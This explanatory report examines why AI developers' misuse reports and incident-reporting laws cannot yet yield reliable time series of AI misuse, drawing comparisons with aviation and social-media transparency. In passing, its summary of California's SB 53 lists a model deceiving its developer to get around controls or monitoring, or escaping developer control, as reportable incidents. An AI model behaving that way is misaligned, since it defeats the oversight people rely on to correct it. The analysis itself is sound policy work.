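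Separate posts also give a company more chances to be in the news. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), a single story about the February compilation, covered romance scammers, accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The Burke Institute had its own post in August, which both *Le Monde* and *Fortune* covered. A reader who judges the amount of misuse by the number of headlines could easily think it had increased.

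OpenAI has also reissued old case studies as separate web pages, which could distort an automated count. Each page states which report the case came from, but the dates at the top are unreliable.

| Reissued case | Date on the page | Date of the original report |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-review job scam | 1 February 2025 | 21 February 2025 |
| "ScopeCreep" malware | 1 June 2025 | 5 June 2025 |
| "Stop News" influence operation | 1 October 2025 | 7 October 2025 |

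OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) and *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) are pages that repeat cases from its reports. Each is dated the first of the month, as is OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), about a suspected Chinese hacking group. The dates are probably placeholders. A program that collected these three pages along with the reports would count each case twice and record the copy as older than the original.

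A reader who counts each publication as a separate operation could count "Stop News" three times. OpenAI first described the operation in October 2024, described it again a year later after banning more accounts, and then reissued the second description as a separate page. That reader could also undercount scam networks, because OpenAI reissued its October 2025 findings on several of them as one page.

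The format changed again in November 2026, when OpenAI reported a sharp fall in the success rate of attempts to extract its models' reasoning, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). This may be more useful than another case study, but it can't be added to a series of cases because a success rate alone doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. For example, if the rate falls from 20% to 5% while attempts rise from 1,000 to 4,000, the number of successful attempts stays at 200.

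### Disagreement over how often the reports appear

Attentive readers have disagreed about how often OpenAI publishes its misuse reports. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called the June 2025 report "annual", directly above a passage in which OpenAI mentioned the three months since its last report. Four months later, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) described the reports as a "monthly series". Nimmo and colleagues wrote in the October report that its cases came from the past quarter.

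None of these descriptions fits the dates. OpenAI published three times a year in both 2024 and 2025, in February, late May or early June, and October. In 2026 it again published in February, June and October, with extra posts in between.

The mistake matters to anyone calculating a rate. Ten cases in a report would mean 120 a year if the series were monthly, 30 if it came out three times a year and ten if it were annual. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it disrupted at least 10 malicious AI campaigns* (2025) treated the ten cases in the June 2025 report as the number disrupted in the first few months of the year. "At least 10" was literally true, but the report was a set of case studies from the period since late February, and OpenAI had published other case studies that February.

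Anthropic's reports are hard to count because it is unclear which publications belong to the series. The Associated Press called the September 2026 report Anthropic's third since March 2025. Anthropic names three earlier reports, from March, August and November 2025, so the AP's count is right only if it excludes the March report. Neither count includes Anthropic's June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts, which Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) called a "threat intelligence report". The law firm's description is reasonable, but the study covers some of the same period as Anthropic's other reports, so some accounts may appear in both.

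Google's series has become more regular. In *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, Larsen (2026), a member of the team, called the May report the "Q2 2026" tracker. The gaps of 99 and 88 days are also consistent with a quarterly schedule. But the reports are still easy to lose track of. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet omitted the one from November 2025 and the two from 2026.

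### Elections, summits and product launches

A developer that chooses its publication dates could time its reports to influence a vote or gain attention at a summit. OpenAI introduced its October 2024 report, published weeks before the American presidential election, by saying that strong defences were particularly important "in this year of global elections". Its post of 8 October 2026 came 26 days before the midterm elections.

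However, OpenAI also published a report on 7 October 2025, a year with no US national election. An ordinary autumn schedule explains all three dates, though OpenAI may have originally chosen that schedule with elections in mind.

The evidence that companies time reports to summits is also weak. OpenAI's February 2026 report came out about a week after world leaders and technology executives met at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, but a company seeking attention there would have done better to publish beforehand. OpenAI had also published in February in each of the two previous years.

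Google's report of 12 February 2026, which gave distillation its own heading, came out on the same day that OpenAI sent Congress its memo about DeepSeek and distillation. Google may have known of the memo, but its quarterly report was also due at about that time.

OpenAI plans some of its publication dates. It held a public event about the October 2025 report with Nimmo and the CNN journalist Jim Sciutto on the day the report was published, according to OpenAI's *AI Safety in the Real World*. *Le Monde*'s story on the Burke Institute carries the same date as OpenAI's post, which is consistent with OpenAI having briefed the newspaper in advance, although a reporter could also have written it that day. OpenAI could therefore have timed a report to coincide with an event, but companies also plan announcements for ordinary reasons.

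Coincidences are also common when there are many events to choose from. Suppose there are 12 notable elections, summits and launches a year, and a report counts as "near" one if it appears within ten days before or after it. If the periods don't overlap, they cover 252 days (12 × 21), so a report published on a random day would be near an event 69% of the time. Being near a model launch is especially weak evidence of deliberate timing because developers now release models often. Stronger evidence would be an internal record showing that the company held back a finished report, or rushed one out, because of an event.

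### Reasons for delay

Many delays have innocent explanations. Investigators may need time to find the rest of a network's accounts or to check their findings. OpenAI compared 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website with material elsewhere and found that 34 were copies. It described the site as it stood on 17 July and published on 25 August, 39 days later.

Victims may need a warning before the public hears about an attack. Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the group, which left time to warn the affected organisations. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI was following a lead from WhatsApp and shared information with other companies and the authorities. Some of the scammers' conversations mentioned what appeared to be the detention and attempted escapes of people forced to work there. Publicity at the wrong time might have endangered them, although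 OpenAI did not give this as a reason for waiting.

When a company is slow to report a threat, defenders may still learn of it from another source. Google identified Russian military hackers using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in June 2025 and described it in November. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had also reported the malware, under the name LAMEHUG.

On a single day in September 2026, Anthropic published cases disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A case from early December would have waited about nine months, and one from late August less than three weeks. Investigations and warnings to victims take different amounts of time, so if they caused all of the delay, cases would come out one by one as they became ready. At least some of the older cases were probably ready much earlier, though publishing them together helped Anthropic show how attackers'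 methods had spread.

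## What a reliable time series requires

A time series is a set of figures for the same thing at successive dates. It is reliable if changes in the published figures track changes in the thing measured closely enough for the reader's purpose. For example, if a developer goes from detecting 20% of misuse to detecting 22%, its count rises by 10% even if misuse stays the same. A reader who wants to know whether misuse has doubled can ignore that error, but a reader looking for a 5% change can't.

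Readers who only want to spot new kinds of misuse don't need a time series, because one well-documented case is enough to show that attackers have started doing something new.

To follow one firm over time, readers need its methods to be consistent, but not necessarily good. If a developer detects a fifth of the misuse of its systems every year, its count doubles when misuse doubles, even if nobody knows the share. A stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares periods measured the same way. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, which presents their method for tracking AI harm with public data.

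The bias does not cancel out when readers compare firms, because one firm may detect a larger share of its misuse than another every year. For a fair comparison, readers need to know both detection rates, or at least that the rates are about equal.

### The conditions

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Fixed definition and unit | A developer starts counting networks instead of accounts, and its total falls |
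| Fixed period and date | A late report moves December's cases into the next year |
| Constant set of reporters | A fourth firm joins three others of the same size, and the combined total rises by a third |
| Published denominator | The number of users doubles, and the product looks twice as dangerous |
| Known or stable detection rate | Better software finds more of the same misuse |
| Marked series breaks, with old and new figures for the same period | Readers mistake a new method for a change in behaviour |
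| Revision policy | Investigators have not yet found the latest cases, so recent months look quiet |

Readers can follow one firm without the third condition, but to compare firms they need all of them to use the same definition, period and denominator.

A change in who reports can greatly alter the counts in public databases of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched one such database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost the whole increase came from two entries. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. The harm itself may also have grown, but not by as much as the count.

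The National Crime Victimization Survey, in which the US government asks a sample of households about crimes against them, is a good model for handling a series break. When officials redesigned the questions, they used both the old and new versions for 18 months, each with half of the sample, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). Statisticians could then work out how to link the two series.

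An AI developer could do the same by running its old and new detection software on the same traffic. Suppose the old software finds 1,000 cases in a half-year and the new software finds 1,500. If the new software finds 1,800 in the next half-year, readers can tell that cases rose by 20%, not 80%. Similarly, if Anthropic had reported its child-safety totals in both the old and new units for one period, readers could have compared the totals from before and after the change.

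A revision policy sets out when a developer will update old figures and commits it to keeping the earlier versions available. Readers can then compare figures of the same age. A total published six months after one period ended should be compared with the total published six months after the next, because investigators will have had the same amount of time to find cases.

### A sixfold rise with no change in misuse

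Suppose a developer has the same amount of misuse in two successive years, but in the second year it has better detection software and publishes a larger share of what it finds.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of misuse | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share detected | 10% | 30% |
| Cases detected | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of detected cases published | 1% | 2% |
| Cases published | 10 | 60 |

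Published cases rise sixfold because the detection rate triples and the published share of detected cases doubles, while misuse itself stays constant. If the developer also published the number of cases it detected, readers would still see a false threefold rise. Dividing by the number of accounts would not remove it. With ten million accounts in both years, the rate of detected misuse would rise from one in 10,000 accounts to three in 10,000. Readers can correct the error only if they have the detection rate, or an estimate of misuse that does not depend on it.

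### Random samples of conversations

The developer could get such an estimate by having people read a random sample of conversations each year. Suppose it handles 100 million conversations a year and each case of misuse is one conversation, so that one in 10,000 is misuse. A random sample of one million would contain about 100 cases each year, give or take 20. The samples would therefore show that misuse was roughly flat, even though detected cases tripled.

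Reading a million conversations at a minute each and $50 an hour would cost about $830,000 and take eight people a year. The reviewers would also read 999,900 conversations that involved no misuse. A sample of 10,000 would be far cheaper and less intrusive, but it would contain about one case of misuse, too few to show a trend.

Software can do most of the reading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool, designed to protect users' privacy, to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Anthropic, where two of the study's four researchers work, can therefore already measure rare events in samples of this size.

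However, a few wrong flags can greatly inflate the figure for a rare event, as with OpenAI's estimates of users in distress. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to find users who were abusing an AI. The list for hateful language flagged 0.010% of messages, but after checking a sample of the flags, the researchers cut the estimated rate to 0.0002%, a fiftieth as high. They also examined 29 messages that their detectors had not flagged and found four missed cases. A developer would need to check both flagged and unflagged messages.

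Checking for missed cases takes a lot of reading. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians reviewed a random 600 of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, without knowing what the software had decided. The researchers applied the "rule of three", by which the true rate of missed cases is probably below 3/*n* if reviewers find none in *n* conversations. With 600 conversations, the limit is 0.5%, or one in 200. That is 50 times the rate of misuse in the invented example, which is one in 10,000. To bring the limit down to that rate, the developer would have to read 30,000 conversations without finding a missed case.

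Some measures reduce the intrusion on users' privacy. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), on detecting signs of psychological risk, proposes that detectors examine only the AI's replies, and that developers test the detectors on artificial conversations instead of reading real ones. It also warns that a detector's probability estimates may not hold for real traffic. Examining only the replies would probably work less well for fraud, because a scammer who asks for a translation gets an ordinary translation. Reviewers might recognise the scam if they sampled whole accounts instead of single conversations, but they would then read everything a person had typed.

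The sample also has to be random. Sharma and colleagues tried to measure a trend using conversations that users had chosen to send feedback on. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. They could not determine why, because the models had changed and different kinds of people may have started sending feedback.

### Planted test cases

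A developer can measure its detection rate directly by having testers pose as misusers. Suppose testers plant 500 cases a year, and the developer's systems catch 50 in the first year and 150 in the second. The measured detection rates are 10% and 30%. Dividing the detected cases by these rates gives the correct amount of misuse in both years:

1,000 ÷ 0.10 = 10,000

3,000 ÷ 0.30 = 10,000

With only 500 tests, the first estimate could by chance fall between about 7,900 and 13,600, and the second between about 8,800 and 11,500. These ranges are still narrow enough to rule out a threefold rise.

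Planted tests don't expose real users' conversations. If each test takes a skilled tester four hours at $100 an hour, 500 tests cost $200,000. The investigators must not know which cases are tests, or they may try harder on those.

Planted tests may not resemble real misuse. If they are twice as easy to catch as real cases, the developer will underestimate misuse by half, though the trend will be right as long as that ratio stays constant. The trend will be wrong if attackers change their methods and the testers don't. Suppose the systems still catch 30% of the tests in a third year but only 15% of real cases. The developer would detect 1,500 cases, divide by 0.30 and conclude that misuse had halved to 5,000, when it was still 10,000. To guard against this, testers could repeat some old tests each year, add new ones based on recent attacks, and report the two groups separately.

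### Estimates from outside

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a trend without a developer's cooperation. Mengesha and colleagues combined public figures on chatbot use with OpenAI's October 2025 data to estimate that Americans had about four million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and four million in 2025. The number of such conversations therefore rose about 1.7-fold, but their share fell from 60% to a third.

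This estimate depends heavily on one company's disclosure. The researchers applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to every chatbot in both years, so the threefold rise in conversations reflects only the growth in users. Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. The researchers also used failure rates from OpenAI's test of deliberately difficult conversations, so four million is probably much too high. The trend could still be right if they overestimated by the same factor in both years. Their model gave a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive.

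The method did worse on deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't declare what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. Much of the missing data could come only from AI developers.

### The aviation record

The best-known voluntary safety reports come from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to share such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates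 American aviation, funds the system, but NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to their regulator.

NASA removes the names from each report and destroys the original. Pilots also get limited immunity. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend the pilot's licence for breaking a rule, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
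- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days.

This had produced more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026. NASA has used them to send over 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem. In 2023, for instance, an alert led the FAA to correct a chart that contradicted the one its controllers used. Reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981.

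The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, however. NASA received about 400 a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but this 22-fold increase doesn't mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and had almost recovered by 2023. The FAA warns that the data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", because some people don't know about the system, motives for reporting differ between groups, and people are more likely to report events that seem serious. NASA does not verify the reports.

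Immunity also affects which events people report, since a pilot who may have broken a rule has more to gain from filing than one who saw something odd. An AI developer's reports would have similar gaps if the developer got legal protection only for certain kinds of incident.

Aviation analysts use other data to calculate rates. They typically divide accidents by departures or flight hours, as the National Research Council explains. Many airlines also analyse data from flight recorders, which cover every flight by a properly equipped plane, whether or not the pilot noticed a problem. An AI developer's logs are more like flight recorder data than pilots' reports, so developers should be able to produce better rates than a voluntary reporting system can.

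### NASA's random survey of pilots

NASA also tried to measure rates with a random survey. Between 2001 and 2004, its contractor interviewed about 29,000 pilots by telephone for about half an hour each, at a cost of $11 million, according to AviationPros' *Panel* (2009). That is about $380 per interview. NASA then withheld the results. CBS News' *NASA Mum, But Airline Mishaps More Common* reported that the survey had found near collisions and other problems were far more common than the government had recognised, and that NASA was anxious not to upset travellers. NASA later released the data but hid details of what the pilots had described, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA releases partial results of pilot survey*.

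The high rates may have been wrong. The National Research Council found that many of the numbers pilots gave were implausibly large, that some questions required information they could not have known, and that the sample contained too many pilots of wide-body aircraft. It recommended against using the public data for rates or trends. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by Congress's audit office, was more favorable. It found that the survey followed accepted design principles and that its limitations were "not insurmountable", but that a new survey would need changes.

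Both reviews found that protecting pilots' privacy made the data harder to analyse. For example, NASA grouped the released answers by year, which hid any seasonal changes. An AI developer that samples conversations would face the same trade-off. Before it starts, it would do best to decide which details it can publish, as the Council said NASA should have done.

### The social media record

Social media companies have more in common with AI developers, since they also publish figures on users who break their rules. Google issued the first of these transparency reports in 2010, on government requests for data and removals. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) counts six companies publishing such reports in 2012, over 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021. Few new companies joined after that. Public pressure drove much of the growth, especially after Edward Snowden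 revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013. The paper found that the reports had become regular and easy to find, but each company still chose its own metrics and often did not explain how it calculated them.

Meta has one of the longest voluntary series on rule-breaking. It first published its enforcement report in May 2018 and added Instagram in 2019, according to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023). Meta counts removals and also labels samples to estimate prevalence, the percentage of views that are of rule-breaking content. It gives each estimate as a range, such as 0.07–0.08%. This method is close to the random sampling described above, and Meta continues to use it though no single law requires it. But Meta publishes prevalence for only five of about 16 policy areas, according to *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an independent dataset.

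Prevalence data proved useful in 2025, after Meta stopped searching proactively for most kinds of rule-breaking. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook removed far fewer posts for hateful content, while the prevalence of violent content and harassment rose. The comparison is loose because these are different categories, but a reader who saw only the removals might have thought that rule-breaking on Facebook was declining.

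Even this series has breaks. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Social Media Today reported that Meta had given the same explanation for several earlier increases. Meta deserves credit for marking these breaks, but to know how much of the rise was real, readers would also need the same sample labelled both the old way and the new way.

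Meta announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. Its next *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08%, down from 0.10–0.11%. Meta credited AI models that had closed gaps in enforcement. This may be right, but a change in measurement at about the same time could also have contributed.

Meta has also changed its schedule. In 2025 it postponed its threat report by a quarter to change the format, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). In 2026 it began publishing its enforcement report every six months instead of every quarter. The report still gives quarterly figures, so that change did not break the series. The labels are confusing, though, because the enforcement data released in March 2026 as part of Meta's "H1 2026" reports came from the second half of 2025, while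 the later "H1 2026" enforcement report covers the first half of 2026.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, the company published no comparable report until September 2024. It then reported suspending 5.3 million accounts in the first half of that year, against 1.6 million in the first half of 2022. Fortune (2024) noted that these figures left out spam accounts, of which X had suspended 464 million. Including spam could therefore increase the total almost 90-fold.

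X also switched from counting reported accounts to counting user reports. Twitter had counted 11.6 million reported accounts in the second half of 2021, counting each account once however many reports it received. X counted 224 million user reports, and Pixel Envy's *X's First Transparency Report Since Elon Musk's Takeover* (2024) found no figure that would link the two. X did publish some rates, including one in its *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*, which puts the share of posts that broke its rules at 0.0178%.

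Detection rates and denominators can be unusable even when they are published. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined reports from eight platforms under European law. YouTube reported that its automated moderation had a recall (the share of violations that it catches) of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. Dividing detected violations by recall to estimate total violations would multiply the count for users' content by 667 and leave the count for advertisements almost unchanged. YouTube also reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

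### Whether AI developers could do this voluntarily

Developers already have most of what they need to produce a time series about their own products. They keep the logs, and Anthropic has shown that it can analyse over a million conversations without researchers reading them all. Sampling and planted tests would cost about as much as a few engineers. Meta has measured prevalence for years and paid the accounting firm EY to audit its enforcement figures. It gave EY access to its data and to dozens of employees, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*. The audit covered only the last quarter of 2021, so it did not assess later changes of method.

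A time series can stay comparable across new models if the developer defines misuse by what the user is trying to do. The category "messages meant to trick somebody into sending money" can mean the same thing whichever model writes them. New products are a bigger problem because they can change how many conversations the same misuse takes. A fraudster who once needed 100 chats may now give the whole job to an AI agent in one session. A count of conversations would fall by 99% even if the number of victims stayed the same. The developer could count accounts instead, but that count would change if fraudsters started sharing accounts.

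Attackers also react to what developers publish. Publishing a low detection rate for one type of fraud could attract more of it. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing an index, with misuse in the first year set to 100, instead of the rate. Readers could follow the trend without learning how much the developer misses, but they could not use the index to compare firms, since every firm would start at 100.

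A developer that honestly estimates its undetected misuse may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, especially to readers who assume that silence means little misuse. Misuse can also move to developers that don't report, or to open models. If 1,000 fraud cases move this way, the published total falls by 1,000 but the public is no safer.

A voluntary series on one firm's most common types of misuse therefore looks feasible, at least for a few years at a time. Comparisons between firms look much less likely, because they require competitors to agree on definitions and reveal how much misuse they miss. The records of NASA, Meta and X also suggest that an organisation may change or withhold a series when its leadership or priorities change. A developer could make this harder by announcing its definitions, sample size and publication dates before it has seen any results, because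 readers would then notice a missing figure.

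## Shared templates and legal duties to report

AI developers could make their figures easier to compare by adopting a common format, or a government could require one. Several shared formats and legal duties to report existed by December 2026, but none was designed to measure how much misuse occurs.

### Voluntary arrangements

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, announced an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. If one member discovers a new way around its safeguards, it can warn the others before attackers use it against them. The members decide what to share and have no public deadline or duty to publish totals, so readers can't tell how many cases they withhold. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced plans in 2026 to include a broader range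 of outside parties, which would help more defenders but wouldn't solve this problem.

However, the agreement could help with double counting. If OpenAI and Anthropic both banned accounts belonging to the same fraud ring, they could agree to use the same name for it in their public reports. Readers would then know to count the ring once.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Companies answer a common questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks and manage incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. Most of the questions are about procedures, so two developers could both truthfully answer that they monitor and respond to misuse, even if one had found ten cases and the other 10,000. The framework doesn't require companies to file a report when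 an incident occurs, and their answers can't be added up to give a total number of cases.

A third kind of arrangement is a shared form for outsiders who want to tell a developer about a problem. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, cybersecurity bodies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The table shows six of these systems and the form the researchers designed in response.

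| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | What it classifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content reports | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | Harms |
| OpenAI, via Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | Flaws |
| Anthropic, via HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Flaws and tactics |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | Flaws |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | Impacts |
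| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | Impacts and harms |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | 6 | 17–30 | Flaws, harms, tactics and impacts |

Many AI researchers didn't know that some of these systems existed. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Only one gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal merely to possess or send. Most collect the model's name but not its version or how the user accessed it, although developers need those details to fix a fault.

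With FLARE-AI, a person can fill in one form and send it to several developers, coordinators and databases. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail, so few of its questions are compulsory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it.

FLARE-AI standardises the reports that developers receive, but not the ones they publish. Developers could still use its categories and fields in their own case studies, which would make the case studies more alike. Counts of incoming reports would still be a poor measure of misuse, because a "flaw" can be a weakness that nobody has exploited. Because it is easy to send one report to several developers, combined counts could also be inflated. A report sent to three developers would add three to the total if each published the number it received. Readers could correct for this only if the developers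 also published a shared identifier for each report.

### The Digital Services Act template

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to a compulsory common format for reporting everyday enforcement. It requires many online services to report at least once a year on how they moderate content, using the European Commission's standard template. The services count orders from authorities, notices from users, moderation on their own initiative and complaints about their decisions, and they estimate how often their automated systems make mistakes. Unlike a threat report, the template covers routine cases as well as striking ones, and the totals are public.

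Anthropic published its report for May to December 2025 in February 2026. The report covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, and the overview doesn't list them. Legislators wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services that store or spread users' content. Web search is presumably in scope, since Anthropic says its search provider blocks web addresses when Anthropic tells it to. Conversations that users share publicly are probably in scope too. A private chat in which Claude helps someone write a phishing email may well be out of scope.

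Anthropic says that the template is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai and that it filled in what it reasonably could. The template's headings suit a website that removes posts better than they suit a chatbot. If Claude refuses to write a phishing email, for example, there may be no content to remove.

The figures also aren't the European part of Anthropic's worldwide ban total. They can include a blocked web address even when no one loses an account, and they leave out bans outside Claude.ai, which the worldwide total includes.

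Readers can partly correct for the difference in periods. If Anthropic banned accounts at a steady pace in the first half of 2025, it banned about 230,000 in May and June. Adding the 1.45 million bans from the second half gives about 1.7 million worldwide over the eight months. Dividing the European account actions by this total would still tend to understate Europe's share, because the European figure leaves out bans that fall outside the Act's scope.

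If the next report covers all 12 months of 2026, its totals will be 50% higher than those for the eight months of 2025 even if the monthly figures stay the same. A common template also doesn't make companies measure things the same way, as YouTube's implausible detection rates under the same Act show.

### Laws on serious incidents

Other laws require a report only after something has gone badly wrong. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

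- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

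A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

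New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to match California's more closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A third such law, Illinois's SB 315, takes effect on the same day and uses the same definition of an incident.

The EU's AI Act covers more developers and more kinds of harm. It generally applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice that sets out how developers can comply. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance another way.

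| | Digital Services Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, under its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Many online services | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models | Developers of large general-purpose models |
| Trigger | None, since reports are periodic | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident, such as one death |
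| Deadline | At least yearly | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who sees reports | The public | State officials | State officials | The European AI Office |
| Public totals | Yes | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | None required |
| Main problem left | Categories | Selection | Selection | Selection and denominators |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In such cases, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

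The deadlines limit only the delay after a developer discovers an incident. Suppose an incident happens on 1 March and the developer discovers it 92 days later, on 1 June. California would receive a report by 16 June, 107 days after the incident. New York would receive one by 4 June, 12 days earlier, if the developer knew at once that the incident qualified.

California requires little detail. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill also set no particular standards for developers' disclosures about how they manage catastrophic risks. The European code requires much more detail, including the chain of events and an analysis of the causes. A developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send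 a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### What the public totals will contain

Neither American state had published a total by early December 2026, because neither report was due yet. In California, developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a portal described on the state emergency services office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reporting section of the law, as reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information.

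These annual reports will cover incidents that the office has reviewed since its previous report, regardless of when they happened, so an incident from November could appear in the next year's total. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. If it starts reviewing more public reports, its total may rise even if developers have no more incidents than before.

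The set of companies reporting to California could also change. The office may let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal scheme, even one that sends nothing to the state. California's total could then fall because a developer had switched to federal reporting. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* guards against this in New York by requiring a developer that complies through a federal scheme to send the state a copy of each incident report.

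A federal law could end some of these duties. In December 2025, President Trump created a task force by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has argued that federal rules override some of those laws. But no federal statute had overridden the states by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A pending bill, H.R. 9925, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping any state law that is more protective than the bill.

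### What the thresholds leave out

The incident laws miss most everyday misuse because almost none of it is severe enough. Suppose 1,000 people each use a chatbot to run an investment scam that costs its victims $2 million. The total damage is $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but no single scam comes near the threshold. Even a scam that reached it wouldn't qualify, because a person ran it.

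The same is true of some of the worst known cases. The table below applies the two definitions to cases from before and after the laws took effect, as if both laws had applied.

| Case | SB 53 | European code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Account banned for one phishing email | No | No |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, eight deaths | No, because a person carried it out and the toll was below the threshold | Possibly, if it had happened in the EU and the model had contributed |
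| Suicide of a chatbot user | Probably not | Possibly, if the model contributed |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Probably not, because known damage was far below $1 billion | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Alibaba's distillation of Claude | No, because nobody was hurt and no weights were taken | Probably not |

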